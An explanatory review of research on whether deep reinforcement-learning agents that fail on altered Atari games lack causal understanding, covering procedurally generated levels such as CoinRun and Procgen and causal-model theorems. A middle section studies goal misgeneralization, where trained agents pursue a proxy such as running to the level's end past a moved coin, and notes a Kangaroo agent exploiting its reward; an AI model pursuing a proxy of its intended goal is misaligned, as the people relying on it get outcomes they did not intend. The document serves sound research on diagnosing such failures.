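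Lake and colleagues accept that people bring a lot of knowledge to Frostbite, and they want designers to give machines some of it from the start, such as an intuitive grasp of objects and physics. Several commentaries published with their article disagreed about where this knowledge should come from. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), a group at DeepMind, argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves* that machines should learn as much of it as possible. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues (2017) similarly argued in *Building on Prior Knowledge Without Building It In* that deep networks could come to build on earlier experience and learn new tasks efficiently without designers supplying the structure in advance.

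If the commentaries are right, the natural comparison for a person who has played games for years is a network with long and varied experience, not one that has only seen Frostbite. The commentaries don't show that such a network would succeed, but they do show why an Atari agent's failure isn't enough to decide whether deep networks need built-in knowledge of objects and causes.

### Competence and performance

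Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to interpret failures by subjects that can't explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their methods to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands.

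The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech, this failure was harder to blame on his vocal tract.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer, all of which apply to altered games: giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each.

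- To limit the agents as people are limited, researchers could make them see the game as people do. Atari agents usually see only shades of grey, so a red boxer may stand out clearly to a person but much less to them. The collapse in Boxing may therefore be a problem of vision.
- To limit people as the agents are limited, researchers could withhold the instructions, mask the familiar objects and count only the first round.
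- To adapt the task, researchers could look for changes that disturb each player equally. Freezing the opponent in Pong removes a clue that the agent relied on, much as Dubey and colleagues' plain blocks remove clues that people rely on.

One of Firestone's examples closely resembles the raised paddle. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to classify objects by texture, so they label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, the networks used shape instead. Such networks had been capable of using shape all along, but training on ordinary photographs had not required it.

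He also describes a difference between people and networks that remained under fair testing. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The images were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so an unfair test doesn't explain every failure. A defender of Atari agents has to name what in the test hindered the agent and predict that the agent will cope once it is removed.

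### An inflated picture of people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The beginners who lost at Pong and scored below random play in Boxing help correct that idea.

Buckner also thinks that critics undercount human practice. He estimates that ten minutes with a new toy, which common sense might count as one example, could supply tens of thousands of training examples. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 separate images per second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. By the same reasoning, 10 to 15 minutes of Atari practice could also supply tens of thousands of examples, on top of a lifetime of seeing things move and collide. DQN still had far more practice, with 38 days of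 play in each game.

People exploit badly designed games too. Buckner describes players of Fallout 4 who spent twelve hours building and dismantling thousands of copper statues because each one earned a few experience points. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, and designers usually respond by fixing the rewards. The same reasoning applies to a Kangaroo agent that punches monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, because it was doing what its training rewarded.

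But Buckner's argument doesn't address the central issues in this dispute. He sets aside the criticisms that deep networks transfer poorly to very different tasks and that they can't tell causes from correlations, calling both open empirical questions. He expects similar biases to affect those debates. That is a reason to design the tests carefully, but it isn't evidence that the agents would pass them.

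He also warns against settling such questions by definition. Blüml and colleagues called their paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. In a footnote, they define intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily but deep agents systematically fail to handle. That definition makes the title true whatever else the agents can do.

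*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) criticizes a related double standard in research on language models, where people take failure as proof that an ability is missing but don't take success as proof that it is present. Something similar can happen with Atari agents. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people lost about 37 per cent of their lead over random play, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that they were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer worked. The deep agents lost between 67 and 98 per cent, and the researchers conclude that they never learned the game properly. The larger losses give some reason to treat the agents differently. But a trained agent might also have learned a safe route that no longer worked, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether people and agents failed for different reasons or for the same reason to different degrees.

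## What happened when agents were trained on many generated levels?

If agents fail on altered games because their training was narrow, agents that train on varied games should do better on games they have never seen. From 2018, several groups tested this prediction using levels generated by a program, and it largely held. Agents that trained on enough levels, usually thousands, played new levels about as well as the training levels. But the same program nearly always generated both sets of levels.

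### How a generator keeps training and test apart

In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The seed fixes every random choice the program makes, such as where to put walls, enemies and coins, so the same seed always produces the same level. Different seeds almost always produce different levels, so researchers can train an agent on the levels from some seeds and test it on levels from others.

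The main benchmark of this kind is Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, agents trained on Procgen levels with seeds 0 to 199 and then played an unlimited set of levels from seed 200 upwards.

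In a contextual MDP, the seed is the context. If the training levels $c_1, \dots, c_n$ come from a distribution $P$ and training on them produces the policy $\hat{\pi}_n$, the generalization gap is

$$G(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{c_i}(\hat{\pi}_n) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\left[J_c(\hat{\pi}_n)\right].$$

The distribution $P$ covers every level the generator can make. Ordinary Atari training has $n = 1$ and no distribution to draw a test game from. With a generator, researchers can measure both terms and see how the gap changes as $n$ grows.

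### Agents that memorized mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained A3C agents in small mazes where the player collects good objects and avoids bad ones, with a best possible score of 2.1 in every maze. They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, while a fully connected network has to learn about each position separately.

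The table gives the average scores of the three best agents of each kind on the simplest mazes:

| Training mazes | Training score, both networks | New mazes, convolutional | New mazes, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Every agent had a perfect training score, but their scores in new mazes ranged from very poor to perfect. Most of this variation came from the number of training mazes. The design of the network also mattered, since convolutional agents did better in new mazes after the same training.

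The researchers then measured how much an agent could memorize. In each training maze, they reversed the value of every object with a probability of one half, and kept those values whenever the maze came up again. Because no object was good in general, an agent had to learn which objects were good in each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still scored 2.0 on those mazes. Agents trained on 10,000 scored 1.2 on those mazes and about −0.1 on new mazes with the normal values.

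A high score on 1,000 levels therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned a general rule. But the same convolutional network scored 2.0 on new mazes when the objects kept their usual values, so an agent that can memorize its levels doesn't necessarily rely on memorization.

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that had trained without any added randomness, putting them back in their training mazes with sticky actions or random starting places. Agents that failed in new mazes still scored highly. Sticky actions expose a program like the Brute, but they can miss a network that has learned only its training mazes, because the network can recover from small disturbances.

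### From a single level to a generator

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) started with a setup closer to Atari practice. They trained A2C, a close relative of A3C, on one human-designed level of a simple game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player fights enemies, finds a key and leaves through a door. The agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four human-designed levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and it did worse than random play on three of them.

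Other agents got a newly generated level for every game. In the most successful version, the levels started easy, then became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. After 100 million steps, these agents averaged 4.51 out of 6.87 on new levels of the highest difficulty. The agent trained on a single level for 60 million steps scored 0.51 on such levels.

Training on varied levels was not always enough for agents to learn a game. In a game based on *Frogger*, agents that trained only on the hardest generated levels never learned to win. Agents whose training levels gradually got harder won 57 per cent of new levels at the highest difficulty. An agent that fails after varied training may therefore have failed to learn the game at all.

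### Sonic and the shortage of levels

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly had familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. Agents could practise on each test level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, so this was not a zero-shot test. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

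A PPO agent trained on all 47 levels finished with an average score of 5,084 on them. It then averaged 3,128 over its practice on the test levels and had reached 3,926 by the end. PPO averaged only 1,489 when it learned the test levels from scratch, so the earlier training clearly helped. But Rainbow averaged 2,749 from scratch, not far behind the best agent with earlier training.

Four people practiced on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for an hour, averaging a score of 7,438. The PPO agent beat them on one level of the Green Hill zone, scoring 8,769 to their 8,166, after training that included the zone's other two levels. On a Flying Battery level, it scored 1,513 to their 6,022. It had also done badly on the training level from that zone, scoring 1,642, so its low test score there is weak evidence about how well it generalizes.

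Researchers couldn't use the benchmark to test whether more levels would have helped, because the games had no more levels. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote that agents struggled to generalize from so few levels and that progress was hard to measure.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, from a team at OpenAI, removed that limit with CoinRun, a game in the style of Sonic but much simpler. The player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the game, and only the coin earns a reward.

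The team trained PPO agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level every time and saw about two million. All of them trained for 256 million steps, whatever the number of levels, and took a zero-shot test on new ones. The team repeated the whole experiment five times with two networks: the small one from DQN and a larger one from IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels solved:

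| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
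| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the larger network, the gap shrank from 33 points at 100 levels to less than 2 at 4,000. The small network still had a 12-point gap at 4,000 levels, and part of the later narrowing came from a fall in its training score.

The larger network had no advantage over the small one when trained on 100 levels, but with 500 it solved ten percentage points more of the new levels. It evidently needed enough variety in its training levels to do better.

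Even the 67 per cent at the top of the table may overstate what those agents had learned. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on a later version of CoinRun without letting it see the screen, and it earned half the maximum score, so it must be possible to finish many levels by running and jumping blindly.

The CoinRun team also tried regularization on the larger network, using 500 training levels. Penalizing large weights helped, and dropout helped somewhat less. Covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles also helped, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining several of these methods was only slightly better than using one, so they may address similar weaknesses.

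Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of the other methods. Random opening moves had a similar benefit in Amidar, perhaps because both kinds of randomness make shortcuts less reliable.

The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the scores were 11.7 and 11.4. In a plain maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 per cent of them but only 87 per cent of new ones, and the gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes. The mazes look much simpler than CoinRun, but the agent saw only a small patch around itself and had to remember where it had been.

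### Sixteen games, and one fixed sequence

Procgen extended these experiments to 16 games, including CoinRun. Several resemble old arcade or Atari games, such as Chaser, which is like *Ms. Pac-Man*, and Leaper, which is like *Frogger*. The seed can determine a level's layout, pictures and enemy timing, but within a level the same moves always have the same results. Sticky actions, by contrast, leave the level unchanged and make the results of moves unpredictable.

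Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, agents overfitted the small sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, agents with more training levels eventually did better even on the training levels. If they were memorizing each level separately, a larger set should have been harder to learn. The researchers attribute this to easier levels teaching skills that carry over to harder ones.

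Larger networks learned the Procgen games faster and did better on new levels. The small DQN network almost completely failed to learn them, although it had been large enough for human-level play on many Atari games, each in a single configuration. So we can't assume that varied training alone would have fixed DQN's failures on altered Atari games. But this evidence is limited, because a Procgen game varies far more than the height of a paddle.

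One experiment imitated Atari practice by putting the levels in a fixed order instead of drawing a random level for each game. The agent always started on the first level and moved to the next when it succeeded, and any failure ended the game. A game could in principle go on forever, but the agent rarely got past the twentieth level.

In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels, so their training scores rose as usual. When the researchers shuffled the order of the levels without changing the games, the scores collapsed. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

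This result is the closest controlled support for the unfair-test reply. Agents could generalize with the same algorithm and games after varied training, but training on a fixed sequence of levels prevented it. The result also supports the critics' practical warning about Atari scores, because the training curves showed no sign of the problem.

### From a yes-or-no question to a curve

Generated levels let researchers measure how the gap between an agent's success on training levels and on new ones changed with the number of training levels. Earlier arguments had usually been about whether an agent understood its game. In CoinRun, the larger network solved 67 per cent of new levels after training on 100 levels and 96 per cent after training on 4,000. Both agents used the same algorithm and network, had the same total practice, and solved nearly all their training levels. The success rate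 on new levels rose gradually between 100 and 4,000 training levels, so any choice of a point at which the agent began to understand CoinRun would be arbitrary.

This curve gives defenders considerable support. Kansky and colleagues had called model-free deep reinforcement learning "inherently hindered", but an ordinary model-free agent learned to handle new arrangements of platforms and obstacles when its training required it.

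Critics can point to the agents trained on only a hundred CoinRun levels. Those levels probably showed each kind of obstacle many times, and the agents learned to handle the obstacles almost perfectly there, but they still failed a third of new levels made from the same parts. A player who understood what an obstacle does should need far fewer examples, so something about the learner must also explain why it first settles on solutions that work only for particular levels.

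The comparison with people is less certain than it may seem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* states that people generalize seamlessly across such levels but gives no human scores. The people who played Sonic did much better than the agents, but they had years of other experience.

Even a small gap doesn't show whether the successful agents have a causal model or simpler rules that happen to cover the generator's levels.

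### What remained of the gap by 2026

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reported on a public Procgen competition that tested how much better training methods could make up for having fewer levels. Teams submitted training programs, which ran for eight million steps on each of the 16 public games and on each of four games the teams had never seen. The organizers tested every finalist three times with 200 training levels per game and three times with unlimited levels, and kept the best score from each set of three. On their scale, 0 is roughly what an agent can earn without seeing the screen, and 1 is close to the best possible score.

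| Entry | Score on new levels after training on 200 | Score after training on unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Second place, tuned PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Organizers' PPO baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The second-placed team kept the basic PPO algorithm but added a penalty on large weights and searched for better settings, including network size. Its agents did better with 200 levels than the baseline with unlimited levels. A poor score on new levels can therefore come from a badly tuned learner as well as from training on too few levels. But every entry in the table scored 0.14 to 0.17 lower when it had only 200 levels.

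The choice of levels also matters. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes a method that trains the agent more often on levels from which it still seems able to learn. Compared with choosing training levels at random, this significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 Procgen games, and in 10 when combined with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the training images.

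More recent work has raised test scores further. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the geometry that part of the network uses to represent situations, to make more room for a game's branching futures. Their agent scored 52 per cent higher on Procgen's test levels than earlier agents of this type. But *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes significant differences between PPO's training and test scores in all 16 games.

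The gap alone can be misleading, as Keshari (2026) showed in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* He trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared its scores with random play on the same levels. After eight million steps, the agents scored 22.9 on new levels of FruitBot, where random play scored −2.7. In Heist, where the player needs keys to reach a gem in a maze, they scored 2.9, no better than random play's 3.2.

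Longer training did not help the Heist agents generalize. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, they scored 6.9 on those levels, about twice the score of random play, but their score on new levels had not measurably improved. Keshari used a modest computing budget and left out some common reward adjustments, so stronger agents might do better.

He also found that test scores can depend on how the agent picks its moves. A PPO network gives each action a probability. In Miner, agents that sampled their actions according to those probabilities scored 5.9 on new levels, compared with 1.2 for random play. When the same networks always took the most probable action, they scored 0.6. One plausible reason is that an agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation can repeat a failing move forever, much as DQN kept repeating a wrong answer in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game. Someone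 running an altered-game test could mistake this for a much deeper failure.

### Is a new level a milder test than an altered game?

Critics have a good reason not to treat success on Procgen as an answer to the Breakout experiment. The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so anything that stays fixed in training also stays fixed in the test. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has only learned to reach the right-hand end can solve every new level. Adding more levels can't show whether an agent is going to the coin or just to the right-hand end, which is why later researchers moved the coin.

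Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction between variations of a task and new tasks. They consider variations inherently easier to adapt to, and rank Procgen as the easiest of their three benchmarks because only colours and layouts change. By that standard, a raised paddle is also a variation. Although it changes far less of the screen than a new CoinRun level does, it is harder because the paddle's height never varied in training.

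Justesen and colleagues tested their agents on five levels of each game with layouts designed by humans instead of a generator. The rules and objects were the same as in the generated levels.

In the *Frogger* game, the agents that won 57 per cent of the hardest generated levels won none of the human-designed ones. In the Zelda game, the agents trained on levels of rising difficulty earned about two thirds of the possible score on generated levels but only 11 to 47 per cent on human-designed ones. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, an agent did about as well on most of the human-designed levels as on the generated ones, though this result comes from a single training run. Training on varied levels can therefore still specialize an agent, to the kind of levels its generator makes rather than to a single level.

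Another Zelda result suggests that the kind of variety in training levels can matter more than the amount. Agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while agents trained on a new generated level every time scored 0.88 on it, even after more practice.

A defender could reply that the designer only needs a broader generator. If a Breakout generator also varied the paddle's height, a raised paddle would be just another new level. This would probably work for the paddle, but a critic could then choose a change the designer had not included, such as reversing the joystick.

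Jiang argues that randomizing over an ever larger space of games is not enough. Someone still has to decide what the space contains and how likely each part of it is, and useful training games become harder to find by chance as the space grows. He proposes a generator that adapts to the agent and keeps producing games at the edge of the agent's abilities. He reports that agents trained this way did significantly better in unfamiliar environments, including racing tracks designed by people.

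## What can passing or failing prove about what an agent has learned?

An agent can solve almost any new CoinRun level by heading for the right-hand end, whether or not it has learned that the coin there earns the reward. When researchers moved the coin, skilled agents ran straight past it. Passing one kind of test therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned what earns the reward. A theorem from 2024 shows that passing a wide enough range of tests proves that an agent has a causal model, at least in simple decision tasks. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent may know how a game works and still play it badly.

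### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place next to the end wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

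Counting only how often the agent gets the coin would hide this behaviour, because a player who ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with the same kind of training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

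Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule $d$ and has no goal:

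$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward function or rule seemed beforehand. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

The researchers tested the definition on artificial paths in a small grid because the calculations soon become impractical in complex games. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward has to be.

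It isn't obvious what the CoinRun agents were pursuing instead of the coin. PPO trains two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin didn't discernibly change them. The researchers then let the player pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall. A single agent can therefore learn two different substitutes for the real cause of its reward.

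### Two explanations of the same failure

The dispute over the raised paddle applies here too. Critics can correctly say that the agents did not learn what caused their reward, even after 100,000 different levels. Defenders can reply, also correctly, that the coin was at the end of every one of those levels, so moving right was a perfect solution to the task.

If the defenders are right about the cause, training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere should help. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much less likely to miss it in the test, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find the coin anywhere in the test even when its position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level.

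Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments gives the critics some support. A mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and in the test it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as this region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though training now contradicted that shortcut.

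When training doesn't determine which feature an agent should follow, the agent's own biases also affect its choice. In one experiment, researchers trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so this preference must have come from the network or the learning method.

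The CoinRun failure is also narrow. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the game works, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. On that account, the agents handled jumping and enemies correctly but were wrong about what earned points. When a Breakout agent misses the ball in a game with a raised paddle, we can't tell from the score which part of its knowledge was missing.

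### When the exceptions are too rare

Having two per cent exceptions was enough in CoinRun, but a smaller share might not be. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when exceptions are too rare for ordinary training to be reliable.

Suppose a level's total reward is between 0 and 1, and the true goal and a substitute goal conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops once the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible may stop at this policy. The same policy can do much worse in a test where the goals conflict in a larger share $\beta$ of levels. If it can lose more than $C$ in each of those levels, its average loss can exceed $\beta C$.

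For example, suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.001 less on average in training than a perfect one. If every test maze has the cheese elsewhere and the mouse loses more than half a point each time it misses, its average test score is more than half a point below the perfect mouse's. The theorem proves only that training can produce such a mouse, and whether it does depends on the learner.

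To address this, the researchers choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly chosen levels, though they sometimes still failed.

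This only works if the designer can generate levels in which the two goals conflict and give the right reward in them. Ordinary CoinRun has no such levels, so $\alpha$ is zero and choosing levels more cleverly can't help.

However, even unrewarded experience of the altered levels may be enough. *CoinRun* also describes an agent called ACE, which learned to seek the coin after further training in levels with moved coins, where it received no information about rewards. This was not a zero-shot test, but it suggests that an agent can sometimes distinguish between two explanations of its reward once it has seen levels where they imply different rewards.

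### What passing enough tests would prove

The moved coin shows that an agent can pass one set of tests and still have a gap in its knowledge that a different change would expose. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what would follow if an agent passed every such test.

They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The probability that a variable $V_i$ takes the value $v_i$ depends on the values $\text{pa}_i$ of its direct causes. An intervention $\sigma$ changes a variable from outside. In a local intervention, such as raising the paddle by a fixed distance, the change doesn't depend on any other variable.

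Let $U$ be the agent's score, $\pi_\sigma$ its policy after the intervention $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible policy. Suppose that for every local intervention, and every random mixture of them,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

In words, the agent's regret is never more than $\delta$. Then an observer who knows the policies can reconstruct an approximate causal model, with probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

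$$\left|P'(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i)\right| \;\le\; \gamma(\delta).$$

The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the agent has some regret, the observer may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

An agent's choices can reveal its model of a game. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the left with probability $p$, otherwise on the right. The agent earns 1 point for guessing the side correctly. An experimenter announces that she will force the ball to the right with probability $q$. The chance of left becomes $(1-q)p$, so a perfect agent guesses "left" until that chance falls to one half. If the agent switches to "right" at $q = 0.375$, then $0.625p = 0.5$, and $p$ must be 0.8.

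The agent may never have calculated this number, but the observer can work it out from the agent's choices. If the agent's guesses can be up to 0.05 points worse than the best, the observer learns only that $p$ is between 0.76 and 0.84. The observer can also fix other variables, such as a lever that might steer the ball, and see whether the switching point moves. The observer can then learn from the agent's choices which variables affect which.

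The theorem assumes the agent is told what has changed, which is easier than having to find out. The result also covers agents that cope without being told, since they could ignore this information.

This theorem is the best available argument for connecting adaptation with causal knowledge, but it doesn't cover Atari games directly. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its score, as when the agent guesses where a ball will appear. Moving a paddle that the ball may hit violates this assumption, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. The theorem also requires robustness to changes in every relevant variable, so success with one raised paddle is far from enough to meet this requirement. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than a complete model.

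The theorem also gives the defenders an argument. If the training data fit two different causal models, no training method can guarantee that an agent will cope when the models make different predictions.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Another theorem covers worlds that the agent's actions do change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any of a large set of goals in the same environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

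$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the one more likely to succeed, so many such choices reveal the probabilities. If a result follows an action half the time, the choices of an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ reveal that probability to within about 0.11 when the goals are sequences of up to 51 subgoals, and to within about 0.05 when they are sequences of up to 201. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

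Good play alone does not require a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next moment while its policy reveals nothing about how the environment works. DQN plans for later rewards, but the main theorem doesn't apply to it because it has only one goal, a high score. The goals that Lake and colleagues imagined for Frostbite, such as finishing with a particular score or dying quickly, would be much closer to the kind the theorem covers.

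An agent can pursue many goals without knowing every causal relation. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. If both moved in the same frame, an agent could predict ordinary play perfectly without knowing which followed the other. That knowledge would matter only when someone froze the paddle, as Blüml and colleagues did.

### What a failure leaves open

The theorems show that an agent that copes has a model, while critics of the Atari agents infer from the agents' failures that they lack one.

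The premise that an agent with a causal model would cope with an altered game is partly right. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out a good policy after a known change. But the agent still has to notice the change, interpret the picture correctly and use the model when it chooses an action. If it fails at any of these steps, it can lose the game despite having an accurate model. This is an example of Firestone's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does.

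Richens and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. No matter how much training they had, the agents failed completely at some goals. Yet the researchers could still recover from the agents the probabilities of each action's outcomes, with a low average error. If the researchers had tested only the goals the agents failed at, they might have concluded that the agents knew nothing about their environment.

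The theorems prove that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the agent uses the model for planning. A defender therefore can't answer a failed test just by suggesting that the agent might have an unused model; someone has to find that model.

### When the picture fails first

In some altered games, the agent's play breaks down because it can't interpret the new picture. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained A3C on Breakout and then changed only the background, for instance by adding a rectangle or some green lines. The ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before. The agent scored 302 in the ordinary game but almost nothing with any of the new backgrounds.

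The researchers then left the policy unchanged and trained a second network to turn each altered picture into one that looked like ordinary Breakout. They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. It trained on screens from both versions, and nobody had to pair each altered screen with its ordinary counterpart.

| Added to the background | Score with the altered picture | Score with the translated picture |
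|---|---|---|
| A fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that changes position | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

The agent clearly hadn't lost its ability to return the ball, since the same policy played well once the picture looked familiar. A critic who saw only the first column might have concluded that it never understood the paddle. The recovery did depend on the altered games, because the translator needed screens from them and the researchers used the agent's scores there to choose the best version of the translator.

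This kind of translator would have more trouble with a raised paddle. It could draw the paddle at its old height, but the ball would still bounce at the new height, so the policy would mistime its moves. The experiment therefore explains failures with new backgrounds better than failures with a new layout.

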